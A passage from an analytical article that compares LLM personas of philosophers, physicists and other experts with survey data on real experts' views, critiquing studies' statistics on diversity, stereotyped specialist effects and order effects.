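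| Should one push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five people? | Yes 22.0%, no 56.0%, other 22.0% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48.0%, products only 26.5%, neither 18.4%, other 9.9% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes 64.2%, no 19.5%, other 16.1% |

The figures for ethical theories add up to more than 100% because some people endorsed more than one. 66% endorsed exactly one of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. A panel with one supporter of each theory therefore leaves out about a third of the profession, including people who combine the theories and people who reject all of them.

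Some of the philosophers' views are closely linked. The correlation between belief in God and the view that early abortion is permissible was −0.65, and the correlation between deontology and a Kantian view of practical reason was 0.5. But most views are only loosely connected. Together, the ten answers that best predicted all the others explained just 11.9% of the variance. A philosopher persona whose opinions all followed from one theory would have much more closely linked views than a typical philosopher.

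Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond than other philosophers, and women were less likely to, so the respondents were not a random sample. After correcting for specialism and gender, the share who would divert the trolley is about three percentage points lower, and the share of moral realists is two points lower. No one can correct for differences that the organisers didn't record. Four-fifths of respondents also described themselves as analytic philosophers, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments, so the results are a poor guide to the views of philosophers in Paris or Beijing.

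### How much specialists in ethics differ

The organisers compared specialists with other philosophers on each question. They left "other" answers out of this comparison, so the share who would divert the trolley is higher than in the first table.

| Specialism | View | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Morality rests on general principles | 75.9% | 58.6% |
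| Normative ethics | Deontology | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| Normative ethics | Divert the trolley | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Normative ethics | Push the man off the footbridge | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Applied ethics | Eating animals and animal products is permissible | 40.6% | 55.1% |
| Applied ethics | Human genetic engineering is permissible | 82.8% | 75.8% |

These specialist effects range from about 5 to 17 points. On moral realism, specialists in metaethics, the field that studies the question, did not differ significantly from everyone else. An ethicist persona should therefore give a similar spread of answers to a general philosopher persona, with a modest shift on some questions. An ethicist persona that was almost always a deontologist would exaggerate a real difference.

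The philosophy of religion is a very different case. Among its specialists, 77.8% favoured theism, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. Believers may be more likely to choose the field, or studying it may lead people to believe, and the survey can't show which. The cause is irrelevant if a persona only has to sound like the profession, but it matters to users who consult the persona because they expect specialists' training to improve their judgement. If the gap existed before the training, it gives those users no reason to trust the specialists more.

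### What scientists believe

Surveys of scientists seldom cover what is right or wrong. They more often cover politics or facts that bear on morality, such as whether humans have free will. *Evolution, Religion and Free Will* (Graffin and Provine, 2007) reports on a questionnaire sent to 271 evolutionary scientists who belonged to national academies, of whom 149 replied. Both possible answers to the free will question stated that heredity and environment determine all organisms, but they differed on whether humans still have free will. Of the respondents, 79% said they do and 14% said they don't.

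Graffin and Provine had expected the opposite result. They suspect that the biologists confused having free will with making choices, which people do whether or not their choices are determined. They may be right, but the biologists' answer is also close to the philosophers'. In the PhilPapers Survey, 59% of philosophers favoured compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if everything is determined. Another 19% believed in a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, and only 11% denied free will. A biologist persona that excused Heinz's theft because genes and upbringing determine behaviour would hold a minority view in both professions.

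Two other items in the Cornell Evolution Project questionnaire dealt more directly with morality. One asked whether "the findings of evolutionary biology can influence and alter morality", and the other asked whether respondents kept their moral beliefs separate from their work. Graffin and Provine's article doesn't give the responses to either item. The first is also ambiguous, because a biologist could agree that evolutionary findings change people's moral opinions without thinking that they should.

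A more recent survey, *What do evolutionary researchers believe about human psychology and behavior*, covered 581 scholars who study humans from an evolutionary perspective. According to the Population Studies Center's *Biggest Survey to Date of Evolutionary Researchers Shows What They Believe* (2023), nearly all thought that the environment people grow up in substantially shapes adult psychology, but only about 40% thought that selection between groups had contributed substantially to human evolution. The second result matters for a system like CogniAlign, whose agents judge actions partly by collective survival. If its evolutionary biologist agent argued that a norm evolved because it helped whole groups survive, it would be taking a side in an open dispute. The survey does not report the researchers' moral views on theft, trolley problems or kidney sales.

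Psychologists have been surveyed about both facts and values. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) invited 4,603 professors to take a survey, and 470 answered at least some of it. The professors rated ten controversial claims from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and rated how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing each one. One claim was that a tendency towards sexual coercion evolved because it benefited the men who engaged in it, which a psychologist can believe while still condemning every act of coercion. The average confidence in this claim was 53, with a standard deviation of 26.

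The question about discouraging research, by contrast, is about what scholars ought to do. Answers to the two questions were only weakly correlated (−0.08 to −0.25), with professors who doubted a claim slightly more in favor of discouraging research on it. So a persona could accurately reproduce psychologists' factual beliefs and still misrepresent their values.

The professors also rated how often moral concern about harm to vulnerable groups is a legitimate reason to retract a paper, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average was 30, but the standard deviation was 28. Women averaged 38 and men 24.

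Clark and colleagues also found that, for nine of the ten claims, professors who were more confident that the claim was true were more reluctant to share their views. The exception was the claim that universities discriminate against Black people, which professors were more reluctant to discuss if they doubted it. If psychologists hold back some of their opinions, published text will give a skewed picture of the field, and a model trained on that text may reproduce that picture. An anonymous survey is less prone to this problem, although professors who fear the consequences of speaking may also have ignored the invitation.

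Political surveys offer only indirect evidence about moral views. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported on Buss and von Hippel's survey of social psychologists, in which 95% were mostly liberal and left-wing. Among the American respondents, 305 had voted for the Democrat in the previous presidential election and 4 for the Republican. Almost all the psychologists accepted Darwinian evolution, but they were split on whether it applies to human psychology. Their shared political outlook didn't produce agreement on that scientific question, and it may not produce agreement on a particular moral dilemma either.

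In one survey, 479 sociologists at American universities answered questions closer to moral controversy, about urban poverty in Black communities, women's and men's choice of occupation, and immigration. Their answers depended most on their politics, but also on their gender, their preferred type of research and their commitment to sociology's "moral mission". This suggests that a persona prompt naming only the discipline omits the best predictor of a sociologist's opinion. The survey doesn't show how many sociologists consider kidney sales wrong.

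Nobody appears to have surveyed neuroscientists or economists on a broad set of moral questions. Economists answer polls about policy, but many of the questions are about what a policy would do. An economist may expect rent control to reduce the supply of housing and still support it to protect existing tenants. Physicists have answered a detailed survey on scientific realism, but this concerns the status of scientific theories, not ethics. Until someone surveys neuroscientists about moral questions, nobody can check whether a neuroscientist persona's verdicts divide in the same way as the profession's.

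### How stable the experts are

Even a good survey records only what experts said on one occasion, in reply to one wording. In the 2000s, psychologists and philosophers found that ordinary people's moral judgements depended on irrelevant details, such as which of two cases they read first. One reply is that these results are weak evidence about trained philosophers, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) discusses as the "expertise defense". But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

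In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, published three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would make the effects smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one, a person diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the other, the person stops the boxcar by pushing someone in front of it or dropping them through a trapdoor.

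Participants who judged diversion first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who judged it just after pushing or dropping gave it 4.2. The order also affected whether they rated the two cases the same. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% did so when diversion came first and 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that order affected specialists less.

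Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were described as people dying. The shift among non-philosophers was about as large, from 43% to 83%.

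Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent roughly twice as long on the boxcar cases, but the order and framing effects did not shrink. Neither familiarity with the problems nor a stable opinion beforehand made a detectable difference.

One objection is that people were reasonable to answer differently when the wording changed. If "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be saved, the certain option is better when described that way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on answers to the second scenario people read, but those answers were much closer to an even split.

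Their results on general principles were less consistent. In 2012, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the later experiment, 59% endorsed it after one order and 62% after the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Philosophers' principles may be more stable than their judgments about particular cases.

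Daily Nous reports that later work confirmed the order effects, and answers to the trolley questions in the PhilPapers Survey also suggest one. Among respondents who took a side, 89.2% would divert the trolley if they saw that question before the footbridge question, compared with 77.5% if they saw it afterwards. (A table in the published results reverses these labels, but the accompanying text and a more detailed breakdown support this reading.) The change came mainly from people who refused to push the man. Some of them may have wanted to be consistent, having just refused to sacrifice one person for five.

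However, the trolley pair seems to be unusual. The organisers had picked out nine other pairs of related questions in which order might matter, and found no significant effect in any of them after correcting for the number of tests. Philosophers' answers on famous dilemmas are therefore a less reliable standard than their answers on most other topics, which is unfortunate because designers of moral panels favour famous dilemmas.

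### What counts as a good match

The order of the questions alone shifted the philosophers' answers to the trolley question by about 12 points, twice the 6-point gap between specialists in normative ethics and other philosophers. Researchers should not compare a persona that answers the trolley question on its own with philosophers who had just considered the footbridge case. They need to give the personas and the experts the same questions, in the same order and wording, or they may mistake an order effect for a failure of the persona.

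The persona's score should also be compared with how often experts agree with each other. Of the philosophers who took a side on the trolley problem, about 83% would divert the trolley, so two of them chosen at random would agree 71% of the time (0.827² + 0.173²). A persona that always chose to divert the trolley would agree with a randomly chosen philosopher from this group 83% of the time, but only by leaving out the minority view, as in the toy example about kidney sales. An agreement rate well above the experts' own is therefore a warning sign in a persona meant to represent the whole field.

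When a persona represents one particular philosopher, that philosopher's own inconsistency limits how often the persona can match their answers. Suppose a philosopher would divert the trolley nine times out of ten. If she answered twice, her two answers would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect simulation, which varied exactly as she does, would also match her 82% of the time. A simulation that always chose to divert would match her 90% of the time, and no simulation could do better on average. A researcher who expected 100% would wrongly treat even the perfect simulation as a failure.

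Existing surveys make it hard to tell how often experts answer the same moral question inconsistently. Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020, the share who would divert the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, while most other views shifted by less than two points. But these are net changes, so if 10% of philosophers had switched in each direction, the total would have stayed the same even though a fifth of them had changed their answer. Asking the same experts the same questions again after a few weeks would show how often they give the same answers, and therefore how closely a persona could match them.

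## Comparing simulated philosophers with real ones

Philosophy has a detailed survey, and individual philosophers publish their answers to it, so researchers can compare each persona with the person it represents. Shi and Haupt did this with 277 philosophers, in the closest test so far of disciplinary personas on questions of value. Each simulated philosopher answered the survey questions alone and gave no reasons, so the study did not test debate.

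### From a profile to a prompt

PhilPeople is an online directory where philosophers can list their work and their answers to the PhilPapers Survey. Shi and Haupt collected 277 profiles, which contained 5,281 answers to the survey's 100 questions. About 74% of these philosophers were North American, compared with 50% of the 1,785 respondents in the full survey.

Each profile became a prompt that began "You are a professional philosopher at", followed by a university and country. The prompt gave the place and year of the person's doctorate, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight areas of interest. It then included an instruction to take the survey as this person and choose from the listed answers, for example "Accept: physicalism". The prompt was much more detailed than "you are an expert in philosophy", but it omitted the philosopher's religion, politics, philosophical tradition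 and answers to other survey questions.

Shi and Haupt used seven models. The strongest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The others were GPT-4o, three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B), and a second version of Llama that they trained on philosophers' answers.

They converted every answer to a number: 0 for rejecting a view, 0.25 for leaning against it, 0.5 for agnosticism, 0.75 for leaning towards it and 1 for accepting it.

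### How much the answers vary

The first measure is the variance of the answers to each question, averaged over all the questions. For one question with n answers,

variance = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is one philosopher's answer and x̄ is the average answer. If half of a group leans towards a view and half leans against it, every answer is 0.25 from the average, and the variance is 0.25², or 0.0625. The real philosophers' average was almost exactly that.

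| Source | Average variance per question | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 0.062 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 0.028 | 33% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 51% |

The real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. On ten questions, Claude gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. GPT-5.1 was much more capable than GPT-4o, but its answers varied no more.

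Part of this gap comes from the experimental setup. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, at which a model always outputs the most likely continuation. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view and 40% reject it. At temperature 0, every simulated philosopher with that profile will accept it, so the variance will be 0 instead of 0.24. Shi and Haupt chose this setting to separate what the models have learned from random variation, and they leave other temperatures to future work. In Suchecki and Florès' simulations of the general public, repeated runs restored little of the missing variation, so a higher temperature would probably close only part of the gap.

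Every reply from GPT-4o was in a readable format, yet 52% of its answers are missing. Shi and Haupt attribute the models' missing answers to unreadable replies and refusals in one passage, and to unreadable replies alone in another. The way they coded the answers may be responsible. For a question with several options, they analyse only one, so a simulated philosopher who answers only "Accept: psychological view" on personal identity may have no recorded answer on the biological view. The survey's organisers treated choosing one option as rejecting the others. If Shi and Haupt did not, their variance figures leave out some of the disagreement among both people and models.

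The result does hold under one other coding. On their project page, Shi and Haupt selected the option with the most responses, whereas the paper used the one with the greatest variance. They also converted "no" answers into rejections of "yes". The real philosophers' variance rose to 0.071, while the models' ranged from 0.020 to 0.040, so the ratio between them increased to between 1.8 and 3.6.

A fairer comparison would use only the 5,281 philosopher-question pairs that have a human answer. The human figure comes from questions that people chose to answer, while the models' figures include many that the same people skipped. This mismatch makes the exact size of the gap in variance unreliable, though the finding that the models' variance is lower is still credible.

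### Specialists who fit the stereotype too well

Shi and Haupt next measured how closely a philosopher's background predicts each view. For a specialism, the correlation is

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p × (1 − p))

where M₁ is the specialists' average answer, M₀ is everyone else's, s is the standard deviation of all the answers, and p is the share of philosophers who are specialists. They tested about 9,000 combinations of background and view for each model, and then examined some of the strongest as differences in percentage points.

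| Specialism and view | Full survey | 277 real philosophers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient philosophy and Aristotelian practical reason | +26 | +1.9 | +68.9 (average of all seven) |
| Philosophy of biology and biological personal identity | No significant effect | +11.4 | +43 (average of four) |

The Aristotelian view of practical reason is, roughly, that reason can work out which ends are good, not just how to satisfy desires. Specialists in ancient philosophy do favour this view more than other philosophers, but all seven models greatly exaggerated the difference. Among the 277 profiles, fewer than five of these specialists had answered the question, which is too few to measure the difference reliably. With four specialists, one changed answer would move their percentage by 25 points. Compared with the full survey, which is the better standard, the models exaggerated the difference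 by a factor of about 2.6.

The link between philosophy of biology and the biological view of personal identity seems to be an artifact of the models. On the biological view, someone remains the same person for as long as the same living organism survives, while the rival psychological view requires continuity of memory and character. Studying natural selection or the concept of a species gives someone no particular reason to prefer the biological view. Yet in GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, simulated philosophers of biology were much more likely than others to hold it, with a correlation of 0.93 in GPT-5.1. In three models, they were also far less likely to hold the psychological view.

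Shi and Haupt suggest that the models treat specialisms as strong cues for stereotyped views, often ones with similar names. Specializing in logic also correlates with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, at 0.72 to 0.89 in the three commercial models. A simple test would be to replace "biological view" with "animalism", another name for the same position. If the link shrank, the shared word was probably responsible.

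They call these effects "candidate" spurious effects, and the caution is justified. The 43-point average covers only the four models in which the effect appeared, and a non-significant result in the full survey doesn't prove that the real effect is zero. But a real effect anywhere near 43 points would probably have shown up in a survey of that size, unless very few philosophers of biology took part.

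The third example is the link between specializing in philosophy of religion and believing in God. Shi and Haupt count it as a success because the real gap is also very large. But the correlation is 0.88 in GPT-5.1 and only 0.40 in the survey's published results. Squaring these figures shows that the specialism accounts for 77% of the variance in belief in GPT-5.1, compared with 16% among real philosophers.

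A model can get the specialists right and still exaggerate the link between specializing in religion and believing in God. Among 1,000 philosophers, 80 of them specialists in religion, the survey's rates give 62 theists among the specialists and 156 among the other 920, for a correlation of 0.40. If a model keeps the 62 and makes everyone else an atheist, the correlation rises to 0.87. GPT-5.1's figure therefore suggests that it simulated almost no theists outside the philosophy of religion, though they are more than two-thirds of the theists in this example.

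Shi and Haupt also understate the strongest human links. They give 0.29 as the highest correlation between a specialism and a view in the full survey. GPT-5.1's highest, at 0.93, would be 3.2 times as strong. But the survey's published results include several higher correlations, all involving the philosophy of religion. The highest, 0.48, is between specializing in that field and holding that design explains why the universe's physical constants permit life. Among the 277 philosophers, the highest was 0.57, though chance probably inflated this figure because it is the largest of thousands of estimates from a small sample. The models' strongest link is therefore 1.6 to 1.9 times as strong as the strongest human one.

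The evidence that models exaggerate links between philosophers' specialisms and their views is stronger for particular stereotypes than for specialisms in general. Between 13% and 18% of the models' correlations were statistically significant, compared with about 5% of the human ones, which is what chance alone would produce. But the models gave roughly two to four times as many answers as the people, and a correlation of a given size is more likely to be significant in a larger sample. The models' correlations were no larger on average (0.08 to 0.09) than those among the 277 philosophers (0.10), although chance inflates the average more in the smaller human sample.

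For a moral panel, the most relevant stereotypes concern ethicists. Among the philosophers Mistral simulated, specialising in normative ethics correlated at 0.76 with answers on consequentialism. Shi and Haupt report the size of this correlation but not its direction. Either direction would be a large exaggeration, since real specialists differ from other philosophers by only about 11 points on deontology. A test of wording such as CoMPosT would not detect the exaggeration.

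Shi and Haupt originally wrote that specialist effects partly drive the loss of variety. In the abstract of a later version, they write only that the two are "associated in part". The weaker wording is better, because a specialist effect makes people within a specialism more alike but also separates them from everyone else, which adds variance overall. A model could also remove all variance in belief in God without any specialist effect, by making all 277 philosophers atheists.

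### Whether the right views go together

As in the toy example about kidneys and schools, the links between views need a separate check. In the full survey, for example, physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, has a correlation of −0.52 with belief in God. Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation between the answers x and y for every pair of questions:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

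With 100 questions, there are 4,950 pairs. Shi and Haupt then compared the human and simulated correlations in several ways, of which two matter most here. One is to correlate the two lists, so that a high score means that the same pairs of questions go together in both. The other ignores which questions are involved. It sorts the correlations into 20 bins, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and compares the shares in each bin using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

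KL = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) and Q(i) are the human and simulated shares in bin i, and 0 means that the shares are identical.

| Model | Match between specific pairs (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.156 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.094 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.089 | 0.362 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 0.083 | 0.062 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.155 |
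| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.202 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.041 | 0.461 |

The scores in the middle column are very low, but even a perfect model would not score close to 1, because so many human answers are missing. The 277 philosophers answered about 19 questions each. If they all answered the same number and chose at random, only about ten people would have answered both questions in any given pair. A correlation based on ten people has a standard error of roughly 0.33. If the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, a model that reproduced them exactly would score only 0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.33²), or about 0.41. The overlap is larger if some people answered nearly everything, so the real ceiling may be higher.

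Claude's 0.156 is still a weak match, but less weak than it seems. Shi and Haupt could estimate the ceiling by splitting the real philosophers into two groups and comparing the groups' correlations. Using individual answers from the full survey, which they list as a next step, would be better still.

### The main lines of disagreement

Principal component analysis looks for broader patterns behind these correlations. A principal component is a weighted combination of answers that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. In symbols,

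R v = λ v

where R is the table of correlations, v contains the weight of each question, and λ is the amount of variance captured. With 100 questions, a component's share of the total is λ / 100. If one trait determined everybody's answers, the first component would account for nearly 100%. If all the answers were unrelated, each component would account for about 1%.

The first six components accounted for 22.4% of the variance among the 277 real philosophers, compared with 28.0% to 33.5% in the models. Shi and Haupt conclude that the models reduce philosophical disagreement to fewer dimensions.

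The full survey doesn't support the claim about fewer dimensions. Its first two components accounted for 12.3% and 8.8% of the variance, and four more accounted for at least 2% each. The total, at least 29.1%, is within the models' range. However, the organisers had filled in missing answers with estimates, which can make patterns look stronger than they are, and Shi and Haupt avoided doing this for that reason. Neither human figure is a reliable standard for comparison, so the claim remains unproven.

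The components are equally hard to interpret. The first component for the 277 philosophers combined questions about true contradictions, philosophical progress, possible worlds and uploading a mind to a computer. Claude's first component set functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, against dualism and two arguments for God's existence. Shi and Haupt describe the models' components as clusters of superficially similar topics, unlike the human pattern, which crosses several fields.

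But real philosophers who accept dualism also tend to believe in God, with a correlation of 0.43 in the full survey. Belief in God and physicalism were also the two answers that best predicted the others, so Claude may have reproduced a real division in the profession. The odd mixture among the 277 could be partly noise, since it also differs from the full survey's first component, which combined rationalism with realism, especially moral realism.

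### Which fields the models predict worst

Shi and Haupt also compared each simulated philosopher's answers with the real person's. They used the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the two:

RMSE = √((1/n) × Σ(simulated answer − real answer)²)

| Field | Average error |
|---|---|
| Philosophy of science | 0.193 |
| Ethics and moral philosophy | 0.234 |
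| Political and social philosophy | 0.253 |
| Applied ethics | 0.265 |
| Logic | 0.266 |
| Philosophy of religion | 0.368 |

These are six of the 14 fields, and the last three had the highest errors. The two hardest questions were whether one would choose immortality (0.485) and which argument for God is strongest (0.452). Capitalism versus socialism (0.444) and capital punishment (0.402) were also among the five hardest. Applied ethics includes most of the questions a moral panel might debate, such as abortion, eating animals, genetic engineering and the trolley problem.

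An agnostic answer is never more than 0.5 away from any other, so a model that was agnostic about everything could not have an error above 0.5. Llama's errors were 0.54 in applied ethics and 0.69 in the philosophy of religion. Claude did much better, with 0.24 and 0.19, while GPT-5.1 had errors of 0.39 and 0.38. (The models' separate errors in applied ethics average 0.37, so the overall figure of 0.265 must come from a different calculation.)

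Shi and Haupt suggest that models do well where philosophers largely agree and badly where personal conviction decides the answer. This is probably right, but doing well where philosophers agree is almost unavoidable. On the arguments for God, the real answers had a variance of 0.17, so giving the average answer for every philosopher would produce an error of √0.17, or 0.41, not much below the models' 0.45. Answers to this question are hard to predict from a list of specialisms because philosophers with similar careers disagree about it.

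Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared models with real economists using a much simpler prompt. They told 15 models "You are an expert academic economist" and gave them 885 policy and economic statements that a panel of leading economists had already judged. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the panel's most common answer 65% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so 45% of the time. Models matched the panel less often on statements about which the economists disagreed. They also matched it less often on recent statements, but about three-quarters of that decline disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for the experts' disagreement and uncertainty.

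The models also chose "Strongly Agree" only 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists, and "Agree" 59.9% of the time, compared with 33.3%. Yet they reported more confidence, averaging 7.5 out of 10 against the economists' 5.8. These models too ran at temperature 0 with one fixed prompt, so the results can't show how much their answers would vary in ordinary use. But they show that a short professional label, like a detailed profile, works worst on contested questions.

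### Training a model on philosophers' answers

If the models lack information about what philosophers believe, more training might help. Shi and Haupt tried this on Llama with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For each of 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers, the preferred answer was the real one and the rejected answer was its opposite. DPO minimises

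loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

where π is the new model's probability for an answer, π₀ is the original model's, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the new model may move from the original, and Shi and Haupt set it to 0.1.

Training brought the distribution of correlations closer to the human one, reducing the KL divergence from 0.155 to 0.062. But the answers became less diverse. The average variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and 15 questions now received the same answer from every simulated philosopher. Shi and Haupt also measured diversity by entropy,

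H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the share of philosophers who give answer x. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when a group splits evenly between two answers. Average entropy fell from 0.662 to 0.605. The effect differed by question: entropy fell from 1.19 to 0.71 on abortion but rose from 0.11 to 0.71 on environmental ethics.

Shi and Haupt offer three possible causes: the model may have overfitted the training answers, the training set may have been too small, or DPO may teach a model the "correct" answer to each question instead of the range of answers. The mathematics supports the third. Suppose that 80% of philosophers accept a view and 20% reject it, and nothing in the prompt indicates which group a philosopher belongs to. The loss is lowest when σ equals 0.8, which requires training to multiply the odds of accepting over rejecting by 4^(1/β). If β is 0.1, that is 4¹⁰, or about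 a million. A fully trained model would then almost never reject the view, although a fifth of philosophers do.

Their training was too short to have that full effect, but it moved the model in that direction. They say the data came from the 2009 survey and lacked explicit demographic information. If so, the model had little chance to learn which philosophers hold minority views.

The improvement in the correlations may also be smaller than it looks. KL divergence compares how many correlations are strong or weak, and the match between specific pairs of questions rose only from 0.064 to 0.083. A question that every philosopher answers the same way has no defined correlation with any other, so the 15 uniform questions must have been dropped from the calculation or given an arbitrary value. Either could change the score without making the simulated philosophers more realistic.

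### The models' answers without a persona

Shi and Haupt gave every model a profile, so their results don't show how much the profiles changed the models' default answers. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 survey to a range of models without simulating particular philosophers. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn had expected larger differences, given how differently companies market models such as Claude and Grok.

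The models also differed from real philosophers in consistent ways. They favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, while about half of philosophers accept eating meat. They chose reasons as the most fundamental normative concept, while philosophers more often choose value. Freeborn thinks that training data and system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, may explain these preferences. He hesitates to call them beliefs, because a model's answers can be inconsistent and change under pressure in a conversation.

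A smaller experiment, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, asked five older models how they would answer "if you had opinions". One model chose to divert the trolley, and also chose the correspondence theory of truth, the semantic theory of vagueness and the B-theory of time, on which no moment is objectively the present. For philosophical zombies, beings physically like humans but without consciousness, it chose "conceivable but impossible". Each of these five answers is the most popular among philosophers, with 37% to 63% support. If the five views were unrelated, only about 2% of philosophers would hold all of them. So a model that always gives the most popular answer doesn't resemble a typical philosopher.

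Default answers like these would make Shi and Haupt's results easier to interpret. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for all 277 simulated philosophers. If that was also its default answer, the profiles had no effect on those questions. If not, telling Claude to answer as a philosopher changed its answer, but the details about each person made no difference.

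## Comparing simulated physicists and security analysts with real ones

The most favourable comparison between simulated and real experts concerns the philosophy of science. For *Physicists’ Views on Scientific Realism* (2024), Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate 30 statements from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). Most of the statements were about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. The main rival view, instrumentalism, is that theories are tools for prediction. For *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5 Turbo impersonate all 535 participants and rate the same statements.

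One sample prompt begins "You are a physicist. Your work tends to be more experimental." It also describes the person as doing applied research, having started a PhD three years ago and working in nuclear and particle physics. The philosophers' prompts were shorter but revealed more, because they included the person's own position in the debate.

For each statement, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera compared the average human rating with the average persona rating. The gap averaged 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Among physicists, the gap was under 5 points for 10 of the 30 statements and only 0.3 points for "Electrons exist". Newer models did no better, with an average gap for physicists of 8.6 points with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5-nano. On a different survey on scientific realism, the physicists' gap was 7.2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out before Henne and colleagues published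 their results, so it can't simply have memorised them.

The largest gap between simulated and real physicists was 24.6 points, for a statement that general relativity is a predictive tool and doesn't reveal an underlying order of nature. Real physicists gave it an average of 37.4, so the personas must have averaged about 62 or 13. Overall, the personas leaned less towards realism than real physicists, so 62 is more likely. In that case, they tended to accept a statement that real physicists tend to reject.

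The personas also disagreed with one another much less than the real experts did. On average, the standard deviation of their ratings was 14.7 points smaller for physicists and 12.2 points smaller for philosophers. Persona ratings formed a bell shape, while human ratings were either spread evenly across the scale or clustered at one end.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found the personas more coherent than the people, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a scale from 0 to 50. They suggest, "provocatively", that machines may be better philosophers than humans. But their coherence score is 50 minus the standard deviation of one person's ratings of 22 statements for or against realism, after reversing the ratings of the statements against it. Someone who rates every statement 50 gets a perfect score without holding any view. A realist who is certain that electrons exist, but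 unsure whether finding true theories is the main goal of physics, loses points even though those views are consistent. The personas' habit of giving moderate ratings, which narrows their spread, may therefore also explain their high coherence. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites other work in which models answered survey questions "too consistently".

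### How a moderate answer can match a divided profession

Henne and colleagues sorted the physicists into five groups by how similar their answers were. The table shows how each group rated the statement that physical theories are instruments and do not reveal hidden aspects of nature.

| Group | Physicists | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Standard realists | 101 | 18.0 |
| Moderate realists | 78 | 35.9 |
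| Realists who accept several perspectives | 79 | 46.7 |
| Instrumentalists | 61 | 71.2 |
| Undecided or inconsistent | 65 | 78.5 |
| All physicists | 384 | 46.3 |

A persona that always answered 50 would be only 3.7 points from the physicists' overall average but would resemble just one of the five groups. Its average distance from the groups' averages, weighted by group size, would be about 20 points, and many individual physicists would be further away than that. When real answers cover most of the scale, almost any rating will overlap with them. The overlap between human and persona standard deviations is therefore weak evidence of the close resemblance that Pizzochero and Dellaferrera infer from it.

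Answering 50 to every statement would miss physicists' 30 average answers by a mean of 17.8 points, because physicists agree strongly with some statements. Giving 70 to every realist statement, 40 to every instrumentalist one and 60 to the rest reduces the average gap to 7.8 points, slightly smaller than the personas' 8.4. Those three numbers were chosen with hindsight, but someone who knew only that physicists lean towards realism might have chosen 75, 25 and 50, for a gap of 11.7. So the personas' averages contain some information about physicists, but not much more than which statements favour realism and roughly how far physicists lean that way.

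### Whether the personas captured a profession

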